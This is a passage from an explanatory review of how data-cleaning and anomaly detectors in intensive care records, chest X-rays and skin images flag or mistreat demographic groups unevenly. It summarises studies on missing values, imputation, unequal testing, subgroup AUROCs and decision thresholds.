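| credit | Credit scores | 150,000 | Age |
| german | Credit scores | 1,000 | Sex, age |
| heart | Cardiovascular disease | 70,000 | Sex, age |

The heart dataset is the only medical one, and the study compares its records by sex and age but not race. The findings on race therefore all come from census data.

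The detectors are simple, and developers use them widely:

- The missing-value detector flags any record with an empty field.
- The standard deviation rule flags a value more than three standard deviations from its column's mean.
- The interquartile rule measures the distance between a column's 25th and 75th percentiles, then flags values more than 1.5 times that distance outside them.
- The isolation forest looks at whole records and flags the most isolated 1%.
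- The label-error detector uses a logistic regression's predictions to estimate which recorded outcomes are wrong.

The standard deviation and interquartile rules are applied to one column at a time, so they miss unusual combinations of values. The standard deviation rule would not flag the hypothetical woman who is 155 cm tall and weighs 138 kg, because her weight is only two standard deviations above the mean.

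To decide whether two groups' flag rates differed by more than chance, the researchers used the G² test. It compares the observed counts of flagged and unflagged records (O) with the counts expected if both groups had the same flag rate (E):

G² = 2 × Σ O × ln(O/E)

At the invented hospital, equal flagging rates would give 400 flags for White patients and 100 for Black patients, but the detector produced 360 and 140. This gives a G² of 19.4. With two groups, a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

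The test is a poor measure of how large a gap is. If the heart dataset had two groups of 35,000 people and the isolation forest flagged 700 people in total, a split of 376 to 324 would be significant. If the german dataset had two groups of 500 and ten people were flagged, the split would have to be at least 8 to 2. Guha and colleagues reported only the differences that passed the test, so a large gap in a small dataset could go unreported.

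One study classed men, White people and people above a certain age as privileged, and everyone else as disadvantaged. The disadvantaged group had more missing values in four of the six comparisons, and in two of the three that combined two attributes, such as race and sex (Black women compared with White men).

Outliers showed no consistent pattern across groups. In several cases, only one of the three outlier detectors found a gap between groups. Suspected label errors were more common in the privileged group in most comparisons. Some detectors flagged large shares of the data, up to 51% of one group's records, which suggests that many flags were mistaken.

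The heart dataset has no missing values, the one problem linked to disadvantage in the other datasets. The other detectors generally flagged its disadvantaged groups slightly more often. In one comparison, the types of suspected label error also differed between groups. Patients recorded as having heart disease who probably did not have it made up 57.7% of suspected errors in the privileged group and 52.2% in the disadvantaged group. Patients recorded as healthy who probably had the disease made up 42% and 47.8%, respectively. If the detector was right, illness was more likely to go unrecorded in the disadvantaged group.

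Guha and colleagues conclude that missing values are more common in disadvantaged groups, but they did not find sufficient evidence that data quality in general is worse in those groups. They offer two possible explanations. Other errors may be about equally common in every group, or they may be more common in some groups but go undetected because the detectors mainly catch the kinds of error that affect the majority. They cannot tell which explanation is right because nobody has a corrected version of these datasets to check against.

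Even a missing value can be correct. In the folk dataset, occupation is blank for people under 18 because the question does not apply to them.

### What automatic repairs did to predictions

Guha and colleagues then trained 26,400 models to find out how cleaning affects fairness. For each combination of dataset, model and cleaning method, they compared 100 models trained on cleaned data with models trained on the original data. They measured the gaps between groups in true-positive rate and precision, which describe the models' predictions rather than which records were flagged.

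Repairing outliers had the worst results. The researchers replaced each flagged value with the column's mean, median or most common value, which made the models less accurate in nearly half of cases. These repairs widened the gap in true-positive rates between groups in 48.7% of cases and narrowed it in 3.7%. The researchers attribute the results to the detectors flagging many correct values. If the invented woman really weighs 138 kg, replacing her weight with the eICU mean of 84 kg would add an error to the training data.

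The interquartile rule worsened fairness most often, in 41.7% of cases, compared with 35% for the isolation forest and 28.3% for the standard deviation rule.

Filling in missing values reduced accuracy in only 13% of cases, but it widened the gap in true-positive rates in 37% and narrowed it in 14.8%. Most models cannot use incomplete records, so the comparison models were trained on data that excluded them. By this measure, filling in missing values was therefore often less fair than deleting people's records, but the result does not show that leaving the values missing would have been fairer. When fairness was measured by precision, filling in values improved it in 30.6% of cases and worsened it in 22.2%.

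Correcting suspected label errors made models more accurate in over 60% of cases and narrowed the gap in true-positive rates in 81%. But it widened the gap in precision more often than it narrowed it.

Developers could usually have avoided the harm by choosing a different cleaning method. In 53 of 60 combinations of dataset, error type and fairness measure, at least one method did not worsen fairness, although only 17 had a method that improved both fairness and accuracy. To find a suitable method, developers would have to test several and compare the results by group, but they normally choose the one with the best overall accuracy.

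### Checking flags by hand or against a patient's history

Human review may not correct a detector's mistakes, because people also confuse unusual records with wrong ones. In *The Human Factor in Data Cleaning*, AbdElazim, Islam and Milani (2026) gave 51 people, many of them data scientists or software engineers, small tables of invented census records. Two records in one table were unusual but valid, and 31 of the 51 people flagged at least one of them, mostly with high confidence. The paper's examples of such records include a woman who works in construction. It does not give a flag rate for each record, so the result cannot show how much her sex contributed to flagging.

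Seeing which records an expert had flagged also swayed participants, and 31 of the 46 who then changed an answer moved towards the expert's view. In a separate task, only five of the 51 accepted a computer's implausible suggestion. A clinician who reviews a detector's flags might therefore reject an obvious mistake, but the study did not test flags from a detector or use medical records.

A patient's own history is a better check on some values. *A framework for conducting GWAS using repeated measures data*, a genetic study of children's body mass index, used the program growthcleanr to clean heights and weights. The program compares each measurement with a weighted average of the same child's other measurements and detects common mistakes, such as pounds entered as kilograms. The researchers excluded between 4.2% and 16% of measurements, depending on the cohort.

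Earlier weights near 138 kg would support the hypothetical woman's recorded weight, while earlier weights near 63 kg would show that it was a mistake. Neither check depends on how her body compares with other people's. But when a child has only one height and one weight on record, growthcleanr compares the two scores with each other, which would make correct values more likely to be flagged if the child is short and heavy. A similar program for adults could therefore flag more correct values in a group that visits hospital less often. The genetic study doesn't report the flag rates by race needed to test this.

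### Exclusions that change who is in the data

Researchers also remove patients because a measurement is missing, without judging their records to be wrong. *Equiflow* (Ellen, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) presents free software that tracks how the make-up of a study's patient group changes with each exclusion. The paper demonstrates the software on a hypothetical study of whether troponin, a protein released by damaged heart muscle, predicts death in sepsis.

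The study began with 126,750 intensive care patients in eICU. Excluding those with known heart disease left 117,489, of whom 17,161 had sepsis. Only 1,094 of the septic patients had a troponin result. Requiring that result raised the White share from 78.0% to 85.3%, while the Black share fell from 10.5% to 9.3% and the Hispanic share from 3.9% to 1.0%. The share of women fell slightly, from 48.7% to 46.7%. The remaining patients were older, with an average age of 69.1 instead of 64.6, and more severely ill.

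Ellen and colleagues' counts allow a calculation of the share of each group that the troponin rule kept.

| Group | Patients with sepsis | With a troponin result | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 13,387 | 933 | 7.0% |
| Black | 1,810 | 102 | 5.6% |
| Hispanic | 666 | 11 | 1.7% |
| Asian | 333 | 10 | 3.0% |
| Native American | 143 | 5 | 3.5% |
| Women | 8,357 | 511 | 6.1% |
| Men | 8,804 | 583 | 6.6% |

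White patients were about four times as likely as Hispanic patients to remain in the study. If Hispanic patients had remained at the same rate as White patients, the study would have kept about 46 of them instead of 11.

Ellen and colleagues link the shift to documented differences in heart testing. They cite an analysis of over 37 million emergency visits in which Hispanic patients had 8% lower odds of a troponin test than White patients, and men had 9% higher odds than women. But a gap of that size is far too small to explain a fourfold difference. Only 6.4% of the septic patients had a troponin result, which seems low for such ill people, and eICU's hospitals differ in what they record. Hispanic patients may have been concentrated in hospitals whose troponin results never reached the database.

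Equiflow summarises each change as a standardised mean difference. For a group that makes up a share p₁ of patients before an exclusion and p₂ after it, the formula is

(p₁ − p₂) / √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / 2)

Ellen and colleagues suggest that a value above 0.1 may indicate a meaningful change. The troponin rule's value for race and ethnicity was 0.2, calculated with a version of the formula for several groups.

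This measure suits rules that remove most patients, but it can miss uneven flagging when flags are rare. If the invented hospital deleted all 500 flagged records, the Black share of its data would fall only from 20% to 19.6%. The standardised difference would be 0.01, even though Black patients would lose their records 56% more often than White patients.

The software's second demonstration has the same weakness. It starts with all 94,458 intensive care stays in MIMIC-IV and keeps only each patient's first, which leaves 65,366. It then excludes patients who had no result for creatinine, a common test of kidney function, or who stayed less than 12 hours. The published counts imply that this second exclusion removed about 6.7% of women and 5.8% of men, but the standardised difference for sex was zero to two decimal places. The exclusion also removed many of the sickest patients, as about 18%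 of those excluded died in intensive care, compared with 6.7% of those who remained.

Developers should compare the share of each group that a cleaning rule removes, as well as the make-up of the remaining data. The timing of the comparison also matters, because ordinary exclusions can remove the patients whose records have the problem. For this reason, *Spatial bias in quality of estimated delivery date records*, a study of pregnancy records, sets separate inclusion rules for each measure of data quality.

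### Unequal testing and monitoring

A measurement can be missing because nobody took it, so differences in care become differences in the data. The testing gaps described earlier between Black patients and others were unadjusted averages. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) instead compared similar patients, using emergency visits at the Boston hospital that supplies MIMIC-IV and at the University of Michigan's hospital. The study paired visits by Black patients with visits by White patients of the same age, sex, main complaint and triage score (a nurse's rating of urgency), and left out visits without a match. This gave 94,320 visits in Boston, including 51% of Black patients' visits there, and 141,510 in Michigan, including 69%.

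| Test | White, Boston | Black, Boston | Gap in points, Boston (95% interval) | Gap in points, Michigan (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 63.0% | 61.3% | 1.7 (1.1 to 2.4) | 2.0 (1.6 to 2.5) |
| Metabolic panel | 63.2% | 61.7% | 1.5 (0.9 to 2.1) | 1.9 (1.4 to 2.4) |
| Blood culture | 10.3% | 9.5% | 0.9 (0.5 to 1.2) | 0.7 (0.4 to 1.1) |
| Troponin | 17.2% | 19.3% | −2.1 (−2.6 to −1.6) | −2.2 (−2.7 to −1.8) |

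White patients had more of the first three tests, and Black patients had more troponin tests. The gaps were much larger before matching. In Boston, 69.6% of White patients and 60.5% of Black patients had a complete blood count, partly because the White patients were nine years older on average. Chang and colleagues could not tell whether the remaining gaps mean that doctors tested Black patients too little or White patients too much.

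Lactate testing in sepsis is a partial counter-example. Doctors measure lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, to judge how severe sepsis is. Pradhan, Haug and colleagues (2025), in *Potential source of bias in AI models*, studied 15,601 septic patients in MIMIC-IV, adjusting for severity of illness and other differences. Black patients had 19% higher odds than White patients of having a lactate test on their first day (95% interval 6% to 34%). Asian and Hispanic patients' odds did not differ clearly from White patients'. Women were as likely as men to have a first test but had 6% fewer repeat tests (2% to 10%).

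Monitoring also differs by group. In *Implicit Bias in Critical Care Data* (2024), Shi, Hubbard and colleagues counted measurements in the first 24 hours of intensive care for 23,426 patients in MIMIC-III. They adjusted the average counts for severity of illness and other demographic characteristics.

| Measurements in 24 hours | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | 34.2 | 32.8 | 32.4 |
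| Heart rate | 31.1 | 30.1 | 29.6 |
| Haematocrit (red blood cells) | 2.75 | 2.49 | 2.48 |

Men had more temperature readings than women (12.2 versus 11.3), but the number of readings for other vital signs did not differ significantly by sex. Everyone in the study had an arterial line, a tube for continuous blood pressure monitoring, so the gaps may be different for patients who are monitored less closely.

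These studies all use records from the same Boston hospital, and only Chang and colleagues add a second hospital. All of the studies find that testing differs by race, but which group is tested more depends on the test, and the gaps are mostly small after adjustment.

A missing test can also create a wrong label. Developers often assume that untested patients are healthy, so a septic patient who never had a blood culture may be labeled free of infection in the training data. A label-error detector that learns from many such records may fail to flag them. Such mislabeled records would be among the errors that Guha and colleagues suspect their detectors missed.

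Developers may be able to correct some of these labels. The University of Michigan's *Accounting for bias in medical data* describes an algorithm that uses race and vital signs to estimate which untested patients were probably ill. Its developers tested it on simulated data in which they had relabelled some ill patients as healthy. With the correction, a model distinguished patients with and without sepsis about 60% of the time, whereas the uncorrected model did worse than chance.

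### How unequal testing could change an atypicality score

None of the testing studies calculated atypicality scores, so the effect of unequal testing on flags is an inference. A result from Shi and colleagues supports it. They trained a model to predict death in the next 12 hours from how often staff took measurements, without the results. It had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.85 for a model that used the results. Measurement counts therefore contain a lot of information, and detectors that receive them could respond to them, including those in Ulmer and colleagues' intensive care tests.

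Groups that receive fewer laboratory tests may be flagged less often during data cleaning. Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022), in *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence*, counted laboratory orders on the first day of intensive care for 36,296 patients in MIMIC-III. Black patients averaged 5.24 orders and other patients 5.86, while women averaged 5.54 and men 6.03. The standard deviation was about 4.7, so a patient with no orders is only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean. A rule that flags counts more than two standard deviations from the mean could therefore flag only patients with more than 15 orders. Such a rule would probably flag Black patients and women less often, since they have fewer orders on average.

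A yes-or-no input behaves differently. Some developers add a missingness indicator, a column that records whether a value was absent. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), which compares mortality models on MIMIC-IV and eICU, fills each gap in its continuous measurements with the median and keeps an indicator for each. If a share q of patients have some feature, such as a missing value, then having it puts a patient

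√((1 − q) / q)

standard deviations from the mean. When half of all patients lack a lactate result, lacking one is a distance of only 1. When 2% of patients lack a heart rate, lacking one is a distance of 7. A missing routine measurement therefore makes a record look very strange, while a missing specialised test hardly matters.

When a test is rare, the patients who had it stand out. About 10% of the matched Boston patients had a blood culture, which puts them 3 standard deviations from the mean on that variable. A detector that responded strongly to blood cultures would flag slightly more White patients, and one that responded strongly to troponin tests would flag slightly more Black patients.

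The Boston figures also suggest how large the effect could be. If a detector flagged every patient without a complete blood count and nobody else, it would flag 38.7% of Black patients and 37.0% of White patients among matched patients, a ratio of 1.05. Among all the emergency visits, the rates would be 39.5% and 30.4%, a ratio of 1.30. The matched rates help to explain why testing differs, but the unmatched rates are a better guide to how many flags each group would get, because a working detector scores all patients.

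If developers instead fill gaps with averages and add no indicator, records with missing values can become much less likely to be flagged. Suppose a detector has 20 unrelated, normally distributed inputs and a Mahalanobis threshold that flags 1% of complete records. If a patient has four missing values, each replaced by the average, only 16 inputs can add to the distance, and the chance of a flag falls to about 0.17%. Fewer records with correct but unusual values are then flagged, but more errors are missed.

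Summary statistics have a similar effect. Many models use a patient's highest and lowest values, which tend to be more extreme when there are more measurements. For a normally distributed value, the expected maximum is 0.56 standard deviations above the mean with two measurements and 0.85 with three. Patients with fewer haematocrit tests would therefore tend to have less extreme highest and lowest values, even if their haematocrit levels were distributed identically.

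Most of these designs would flag fewer records from a group that had less testing. The main exceptions are detectors that treat a missing routine measurement as a sign of an unfamiliar record, and systems like COMPOSER that compare patients with examples chosen for their complete data.

Changes in clinical practice can also alter the link between missing values and outcomes, according to *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025), a study of bloodstream infections. If a hospital began measuring lactate less often, a detector with older reference data might flag more patients merely because their care followed the new practice.

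### How filling in missing values affects each group

Developers fill in missing values by imputation, and the method they choose can change which patients benefit from a model. Jeanselme and colleagues compared four imputation methods on MIMIC-III. After applying each one, they trained a logistic regression on the first day's laboratory results to predict death within the following seven days.

| Method | How it fills a gap | AUROC for all patients |
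|---|---|---|
| Median | Uses the median of all patients | 0.748 |
| MICE | Predicts the value from the patient's other results, several times over | 0.742 |
| Group MICE | Also uses the patient's group, such as race | 0.738 |
| Group MICE with indicators | Also tells the model which values were missing | 0.786 |

MICE and Group MICE have similar overall AUROCs, but they differed when Jeanselme and colleagues assumed that the 30% of patients with the highest predicted risk would get priority care. Compared with MICE, Group MICE halved the priority given to Black patients and doubled the gap in missed high-risk cases between them and other patients. Group MICE was the worst method for Black patients, but it produced the smallest such gap between women and men.

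The exact size of the effect on Black patients is uncertain because the test set held about 3,600 people, of whom perhaps 350 were Black, and only some of those died within the week. Simulations give firmer evidence that the effect can occur. The researchers simulated 10,100 people, 100 of them from a minority, and repeated the experiment 100 times for each of three reasons why data might be missing. When the minority had less access to care, Group MICE led to an AUROC about 0.1 higher for the minority than MICE did, with almost no difference for the population as a whole. When data were missing because testing guidelines suited only the majority, MICE was better for the minority.

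The best method therefore depends on why values are missing, which researchers cannot determine from the data alone. Missingness indicators gave the best overall result in MIMIC-III. Guha and colleagues found a related benefit from marking missing categorical values with a placeholder, which improved fairness in 35 cases, compared with 18 for other ways of filling them. But in Jeanselme and colleagues' simulation of unequal access to care, adding indicators made predictions worse for the minority.

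Imputation could also change flag rates, although neither team tested this. Suppose a group has a higher average on some blood test than other patients. Median imputation moves the group's incomplete records towards the overall centre, where they are less likely to be flagged. Group MICE would fill the gaps with values closer to the group's own average, which may be more accurate but would leave the records further from the centre and more likely to be flagged.

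Few developers check for such effects. *Machine Learning and Public Health* (2025), a systematic review, found that 23 of 35 studies described their sampling and handling of missing data in reasonable detail. Few measured how imputation affected their model's performance, and none assessed whether the model's errors disproportionately affected particular groups. Jeanselme and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with several imputation methods and comparing the results for each group, which requires no new data except each person's group membership.

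## Medical images: chest X-rays and skin lesions

Researchers who work with medical images have directly studied how much of a gap in atypicality scores comes from leaving a group out of training, which the intensive care tests could not show. They trained many detectors on different mixes of patients and compared how each one scored the same groups. Others have compared detectors and classifiers by skin tone, which MIMIC and eICU do not record.

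### Detectors trained on healthy chest X-rays

In *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection*, Meissen, Breuer and colleagues (2024) studied detectors that learn what healthy chest X-rays look like and flag images that differ. These flags are meant to find disease, so a diseased image should be flagged. A healthy image can be wrongly flagged for the same reason that a sound patient record can.

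The team used three public collections: MIMIC-CXR, with 371,110 X-rays from the Boston hospital that supplies MIMIC-IV; ChestX-ray14, with 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health in Maryland; and CheXpert, with 224,316 from Stanford Hospital. They trained an autoencoder only on images labeled as having no abnormality. They repeated the work with a second type of detector and found the same pattern.

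The study compared men with women, patients aged up to 31 with those aged 61 or over, and Black with White patients. For each pair, one group's share of the training images ranged from 0% to 100%, while the total number of images stayed the same. In the test sets, the two groups were the same size and half of the images showed disease. The study used 1,560 trained models in total.

The comparison by race covers only Black and White patients in MIMIC-CXR, because Asian, Latin and other groups had too few images. CheXpert also records ethnicity, but the same design would have left only about 500 images for training. Meissen and colleagues expect similar effects in the other groups but could not test for them.

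### An AUROC for each subgroup

To measure performance by group, the researchers introduced the subgroup AUROC, or sAUROC. At every threshold, it takes the true-positive rate from all diseased images and the false-positive rate only from the healthy images of one group. The area under the resulting curve, leaving ties aside, is

sAUROC(g) = P(S_diseased > S_healthy,g)

where S_diseased is the score of a random diseased image from anyone and S_healthy,g is the score of a random healthy image from group g. If the value for women is 0.60, a healthy woman's image looks more atypical than a diseased image 40% of the time. A low value therefore warns of false flags on healthy members of the group.

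An ordinary AUROC, calculated separately within each group, can miss this problem. If a detector raised every woman's score by the same amount, the ranking among women would stay the same, and so would their ordinary AUROC, but more healthy women would exceed a threshold shared with men. In the experiments, as a group's share of the training images fell, its scores rose, and so did its false-positive rate at a threshold that caught 95% of disease. The ordinary AUROC did not follow the same pattern.

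Because the sAUROC pools diseased images from all groups, it cannot show whether the detector misses more disease in one group than in another. It also averages over all thresholds, including many that no hospital would use.

### The "fairness laws"

A group's sAUROC rose almost linearly with its share of the training images. Meissen and colleagues call this relationship a "fairness law", by analogy with the scaling laws that relate a language model's performance to its size and training data.

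| Group | Rise in sAUROC as the group's share goes from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Women | 0.089 |
| Men | 0.050 |
| Aged up to 31 | 0.074 |
| Aged 61 or over | 0.040 |

Using these lines, a developer can estimate a detector's performance for any training mix from two measurements, one from a detector trained without the group and one from a detector trained only on it. These estimates differed from the true sAUROC by an average of only 0.006 for sex and age and 0.005 for race. The pattern has been seen in three collections and two detectors, so "laws" is a strong word for it, but a developer could check it on new data by training only one more detector, on a mixed set.

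The slopes also predict how far a different mix can close a gap. If w is the share of women in training and G is the gap between men and women when the shares are equal, then

gap = G − (0.089 + 0.050) × (w − 0.5)

When men and women made up equal shares of the ChestX-ray14 training data, sAUROC was 0.71 for men and 0.60 for women, so G is 0.11. The formula predicts a gap of about 0.04 even with only women in the training data, which fits the finding that the fairest mix for that collection contained no men. More than a third of the predicted narrowing comes from worse results for men rather than better results for women. The gap closed in the other two collections, at 70% women in CheXpert and 80% women in MIMIC-CXR.

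### Gaps that remained at equal representation

Training the detectors on equal shares of each group did not equalize sAUROC across sexes or age groups. It was significantly higher for men than for women in all three collections. It was also higher for older patients than for younger ones in two collections, but in MIMIC-CXR it was 0.73 for younger patients and 0.63 for older ones.

The gap between men and women in ChestX-ray14 could lead to many more false flags for women. Under the normal assumption used earlier, values of 0.71 and 0.60 imply that healthy women's scores were about 0.42 standard deviations higher than healthy men's. A threshold that flagged 5% of healthy men would then flag about 11% of healthy women, though these rates are calculated, not measured. By the same calculation, a threshold low enough to catch 95% of disease would flag about 81% of healthy men and 90% of healthy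 women, so the detector would be of little use for either group.

The results for race were different. When Black and White patients made up equal shares of the training data, the main detector's sAUROC did not differ significantly between them. Black patients' results depended more on their share of the training data than White patients' did, and the line for White patients fit poorly, with a correlation of 0.40. In MIMIC-CXR, leaving Black patients out did some harm, but there was no clear sign of a lasting difference once they were included. The eICU autoencoder results instead suggested a lasting difference and little effect from leaving patients out. The two datasets are hard to compare because eICU combines data from 208 hospitals and MIMIC-CXR comes from one.

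The finding of no significant difference by race is also less secure than it may seem. The statistical test compared ten training runs with different random seeds, so it is better evidence that the result would hold after retraining than that it would hold for other patients. The result also may not hold for other kinds of image. Bercea (2023) reports significant biases related to race, sex and scanner type in detectors used to find Alzheimer's disease on brain scans.

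In a further experiment, Meissen and colleagues trained detectors on roughly the mix of patients that the Boston hospital treats, and found that the gaps by sex and age added up. The gap between men and women was 0.042 among young patients and 0.085 among old ones, and the gap between young and old was 0.112 among women and 0.068 among men. The detectors therefore scored about 0.15 lower on old women than on young men, a larger gap than separate comparisons by sex and by age would show. Results for Black and White patients were similar overall, although slightly worse for Black patients within the combined groups.

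The researchers suspect that healthy images from some groups are harder for a detector to learn. Label errors could also contribute. Software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and its mistakes are especially common for the oldest patients. If some "healthy" images of older women actually show disease, a detector is right to flag them, but the researchers count those flags as false positives.

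### Unfamiliar skin images by skin tone

The most direct evidence for skin images comes from Kim, Tadesse and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermatology using Input Perturbation and Subset Scanning*. They trained a classifier on ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 magnified images of skin lesions, but left out two rare diagnoses, dermatofibroma and vascular lesions. They then tested whether detectors flagged images of those diagnoses as unfamiliar, along with images from SD-198, which were taken mostly with ordinary cameras and phones.

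Neither collection came with skin tones, so the researchers estimated them from the colour of the healthy skin in each image:

angle = arctan((L − 50) / b) × 180/π

L is the skin's average brightness and b is its average yellowness. They classed an angle above 41° as light, 28° to 41° as intermediate and anything lower as dark. The angle measures colour in a photograph, which lighting can change, and is only loosely related to race.

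The table gives some of their AUROCs. ODIN is a version of the confidence score computed after slightly altering the image. Subset scanning, the researchers' own method, searches the network's layers for unusual activity.

| Images to detect | Detector | Light | Intermediate | Dark | Dark-skin images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatofibroma | Confidence | 0.810 | 0.807 | 0.749 | 10 |
| Vascular lesions | ODIN | 0.640 | 0.649 | 0.894 | 9 |
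| SD-198 | Confidence | 0.758 | 0.737 | 0.732 | 326 |
| SD-198 | Subset scanning | 0.893 | 0.920 | 0.923 | 326 |

In 13 of 18 comparisons, detectors recognised unfamiliar images most easily when the skin was dark. Kim and colleagues suggest that the shortage of dark skin in the training data may partly explain this. But ten of the 13 come from the two rare diagnoses, which have only nine or ten dark-skin images each. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.77 from nine images has a margin of error of nearly ±0.2. SD-198 had 326 images of dark skin, and these were the easiest to detect in three of six comparisons, with small differences.

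All of these images ought to be flagged. Even if the result were firm, a higher AUROC for dark skin could mean either that the detector works better there or that it gives high scores to any image of dark skin, including ordinary ones. These explanations have opposite implications for patients. Telling them apart requires scores for familiar lesions on dark skin, but the researchers divided only the unfamiliar images by skin tone, so the false-flag rate for dark skin remains unknown.

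### Adjusting confidence instead of flagging

An atypicality score can also correct a model's confidence, without any threshold or flag. Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*, define the atypicality of an image x as

a(x) = −max_y log P(x | y)

where P(x | y) is the probability density of such an image among training images of class y. An image is atypical if it would be unusual in every class. To estimate the densities, the researchers take the network's internal representation of each training image and fit a normal distribution to each class, with one covariance matrix shared by all classes. Apart from constants, a(x) is then half the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. Using the average distance to the five nearest training images instead gave broadly the same results.

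They first tested whether atypicality provides information that confidence does not. In datasets of everyday photographs and text, predictions for atypical inputs were less accurate and more overconfident, even among predictions with similar confidence. For a large network on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, confidence differed from accuracy by an average of 2.9 percentage points in the most typical fifth of images and 8.4 points in the most atypical fifth. They also proved that overconfidence grows with atypicality in a simple logistic model with normally distributed data.

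Developers commonly correct overconfidence by temperature scaling, which shrinks every prediction towards uncertainty by the same factor. Yuksekgonul and colleagues let the factor depend on atypicality and add a correction for each class:

log P_new(y | x) = φ(a(x)) × log P(y | x) + S_y + constant

Here φ is a quadratic function of atypicality, S_y is the correction for class y, and the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model gives a lesion a 90% chance of being benign and a 10% chance of being malignant. If the lesion is atypical and φ is 0.5, the odds that it is benign fall from 9 to 3, and the probability falls to 75%. The class corrections can also change the predicted class. With the same φ, a 60% chance of being benign would become 55%, and a correction that multiplied the odds of malignancy by 1.35 would reduce it to 48%.

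On ImageNet, the method reduced the average error in the most atypical fifth from 8.4 points to 2.6, compared with 3.7 for temperature scaling. The researchers then applied it to Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of 16,577 clinical images of skin conditions. Annotators had rated the skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, from type 1 (lightest) to type 6 (darkest). The task was to sort the images into nine classes, such as inflammatory conditions and malignant melanoma. The researchers used a quarter of the images to fit the corrections. Of these, 1,950 showed skin of types 1 and 2, 1,509 showed types 3 and 4, and only 555 showed types 5 and 6.

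The method improved accuracy and calibration in every skin tone group without using skin tone labels. Its accuracy was 69% in its worst group, compared with 63% in the best group for both ordinary temperature scaling and a separate temperature for each skin tone. Its average calibration error was 7.2 points in its worst group, close to the other methods' 6.2 points in their best group. Yuksekgonul and colleagues suggest that it beat using a separate temperature for each skin tone because some groups had too few images for a reliable fit.

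Atypicality probably explains less of the gain in accuracy than it seems to. Of the 16,577 images, 10,886 show inflammatory conditions, so a program that always gave that answer would be right 66% of the time. The original classifier was less accurate than this even in its best group. Temperature scaling cannot correct a bias between classes because it does not change which class ranks first, but class corrections can. The skin tone comparison did not include a method that used class corrections alone, so it is unclear how much atypicality added. The calibration results and the ImageNet experiments are better evidence that atypicality itself helps.

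Adjusting confidence for atypical patients has an advantage over abstention because everyone keeps a prediction, so no group loses more predictions than another. But it can still affect groups unequally. If images of dark skin tend to be more atypical, the method will change their predictions more, and fewer true melanomas may reach the level of risk at which a doctor orders a biopsy. Developers would need to check missed cases by skin tone before relying on it.

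### Equal ranking and unequal false alarms

In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) show why a hospital should not be reassured just because a model ranks patients equally well in every racial group. They tested 117 chest X-ray models, one for each pairing of nine image-processing networks with 13 findings, such as pneumonia or a collapsed lung. Each model used a single threshold for all patients, set to detect 80% of positive cases in validation data.

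For each model, the researchers calculated the difference between the highest and lowest values among racial groups. This difference is above zero even when the model performs equally well for all groups, so they also estimated how large it would be by chance.

| Largest difference between racial groups | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant AUROC difference | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
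| Median AUROC difference (expected by chance) | 0.060 (0.046) | 0.034 (0.033) |
| Models with a significant false-positive difference | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median difference in false positives per 100 X-rays without the finding (expected by chance) | 12 (4) | 6 (3) |

The AUROC here is the ordinary one, computed within each group, so it doesn't change when all of a group's scores shift by the same amount. The figures for MIMIC-CXR patients under 40 show such a shift. The models typically raised a false alarm on 13 of 100 X-rays without the finding for Hispanic patients and 28 of 100 for White patients. When the finding was present, they detected it in 50 of 100 X-rays for Hispanic patients and 70 of 100 for White patients. If scores are normally distributed, both pairs of rates correspond to an AUROC of nearly 0.8. The models separated X-rays with and without the finding about equally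 well in both groups, but Hispanic patients' scores were lower overall, so the same threshold produced fewer false alarms and more missed diagnoses for them.

These models detect particular diseases, not unfamiliar images, so their results cannot predict which group an atypicality detector would flag more. They do show that an audit must examine error rates at the threshold in use, because comparing only AUROCs within each hospital would have revealed no significant racial difference in any of the 117 models. Even that would not prove that the models ranked patients equally well across racial groups, since in MIMIC-CXR an AUROC difference typically had to exceed about 0.08 to be significant.

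Training the networks differently did little to change the false-positive gap. Lotfinia and colleagues trained 22 more networks, some on equal numbers of X-rays from each racial category, and also tested an untrained network with random settings. The median gap within hospitals was 9.6 per 100 with racially balanced training and 9.3 with the untrained network, compared with 9.2 for the original nine networks. They therefore suggest that developers examine the threshold before retraining a model, although they did not test whether separate thresholds would remove the gap safely.

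Pooling the hospitals or treating each image as independent could have produced misleading results. When the researchers pooled the hospitals, 40 of the 117 models showed a significant racial difference in AUROC, even though none did within either hospital. The hospitals had different racial mixes, so part of the apparent racial difference was a difference between hospitals. Many patients also had several X-rays, which tend to get similar scores. The researchers shuffled the race labels among patients so that any remaining difference was due to chance. A test that treated each image as independent still found a significant difference in false positives 52% of the time, while a test that resampled whole patients did so 5% of the time, as expected.

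## Simulations of why detectors flag one group more

Researchers can seldom tell from hospital data why a detector flags one group more than another, because the groups differ in size, spread and record quality at once. Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024), in *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, used simulated data to separate these causes. They began with two groups that had equal numbers of records and of true outliers, introduced one bias at a time, and observed how four detectors responded.

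### The simulated records

Groups A and B each had 1,000 records, of which 100 were outliers in the main tests. Every record had 15 variables. Five differed between the groups but were unrelated to being an outlier, five distinguished outliers from ordinary records, and five were irrelevant to both. The researchers defined a fair detector as one that bases its flags only on the variables that distinguish outliers.

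Each test used two kinds of outlier. Clustered outliers resembled one another, as would happen if one ward always recorded weights in pounds. Scattered outliers were extreme in different ways, like isolated typing mistakes.

The planted biases always affected group B:

- For unequal group size, the researchers deleted between 1% and 80% of B's records at random.
- For under-representation of true outliers, they deleted up to 80% of B's outliers and kept its ordinary records.
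- For measurement error, they increased the spread of B's values or shifted B's average.
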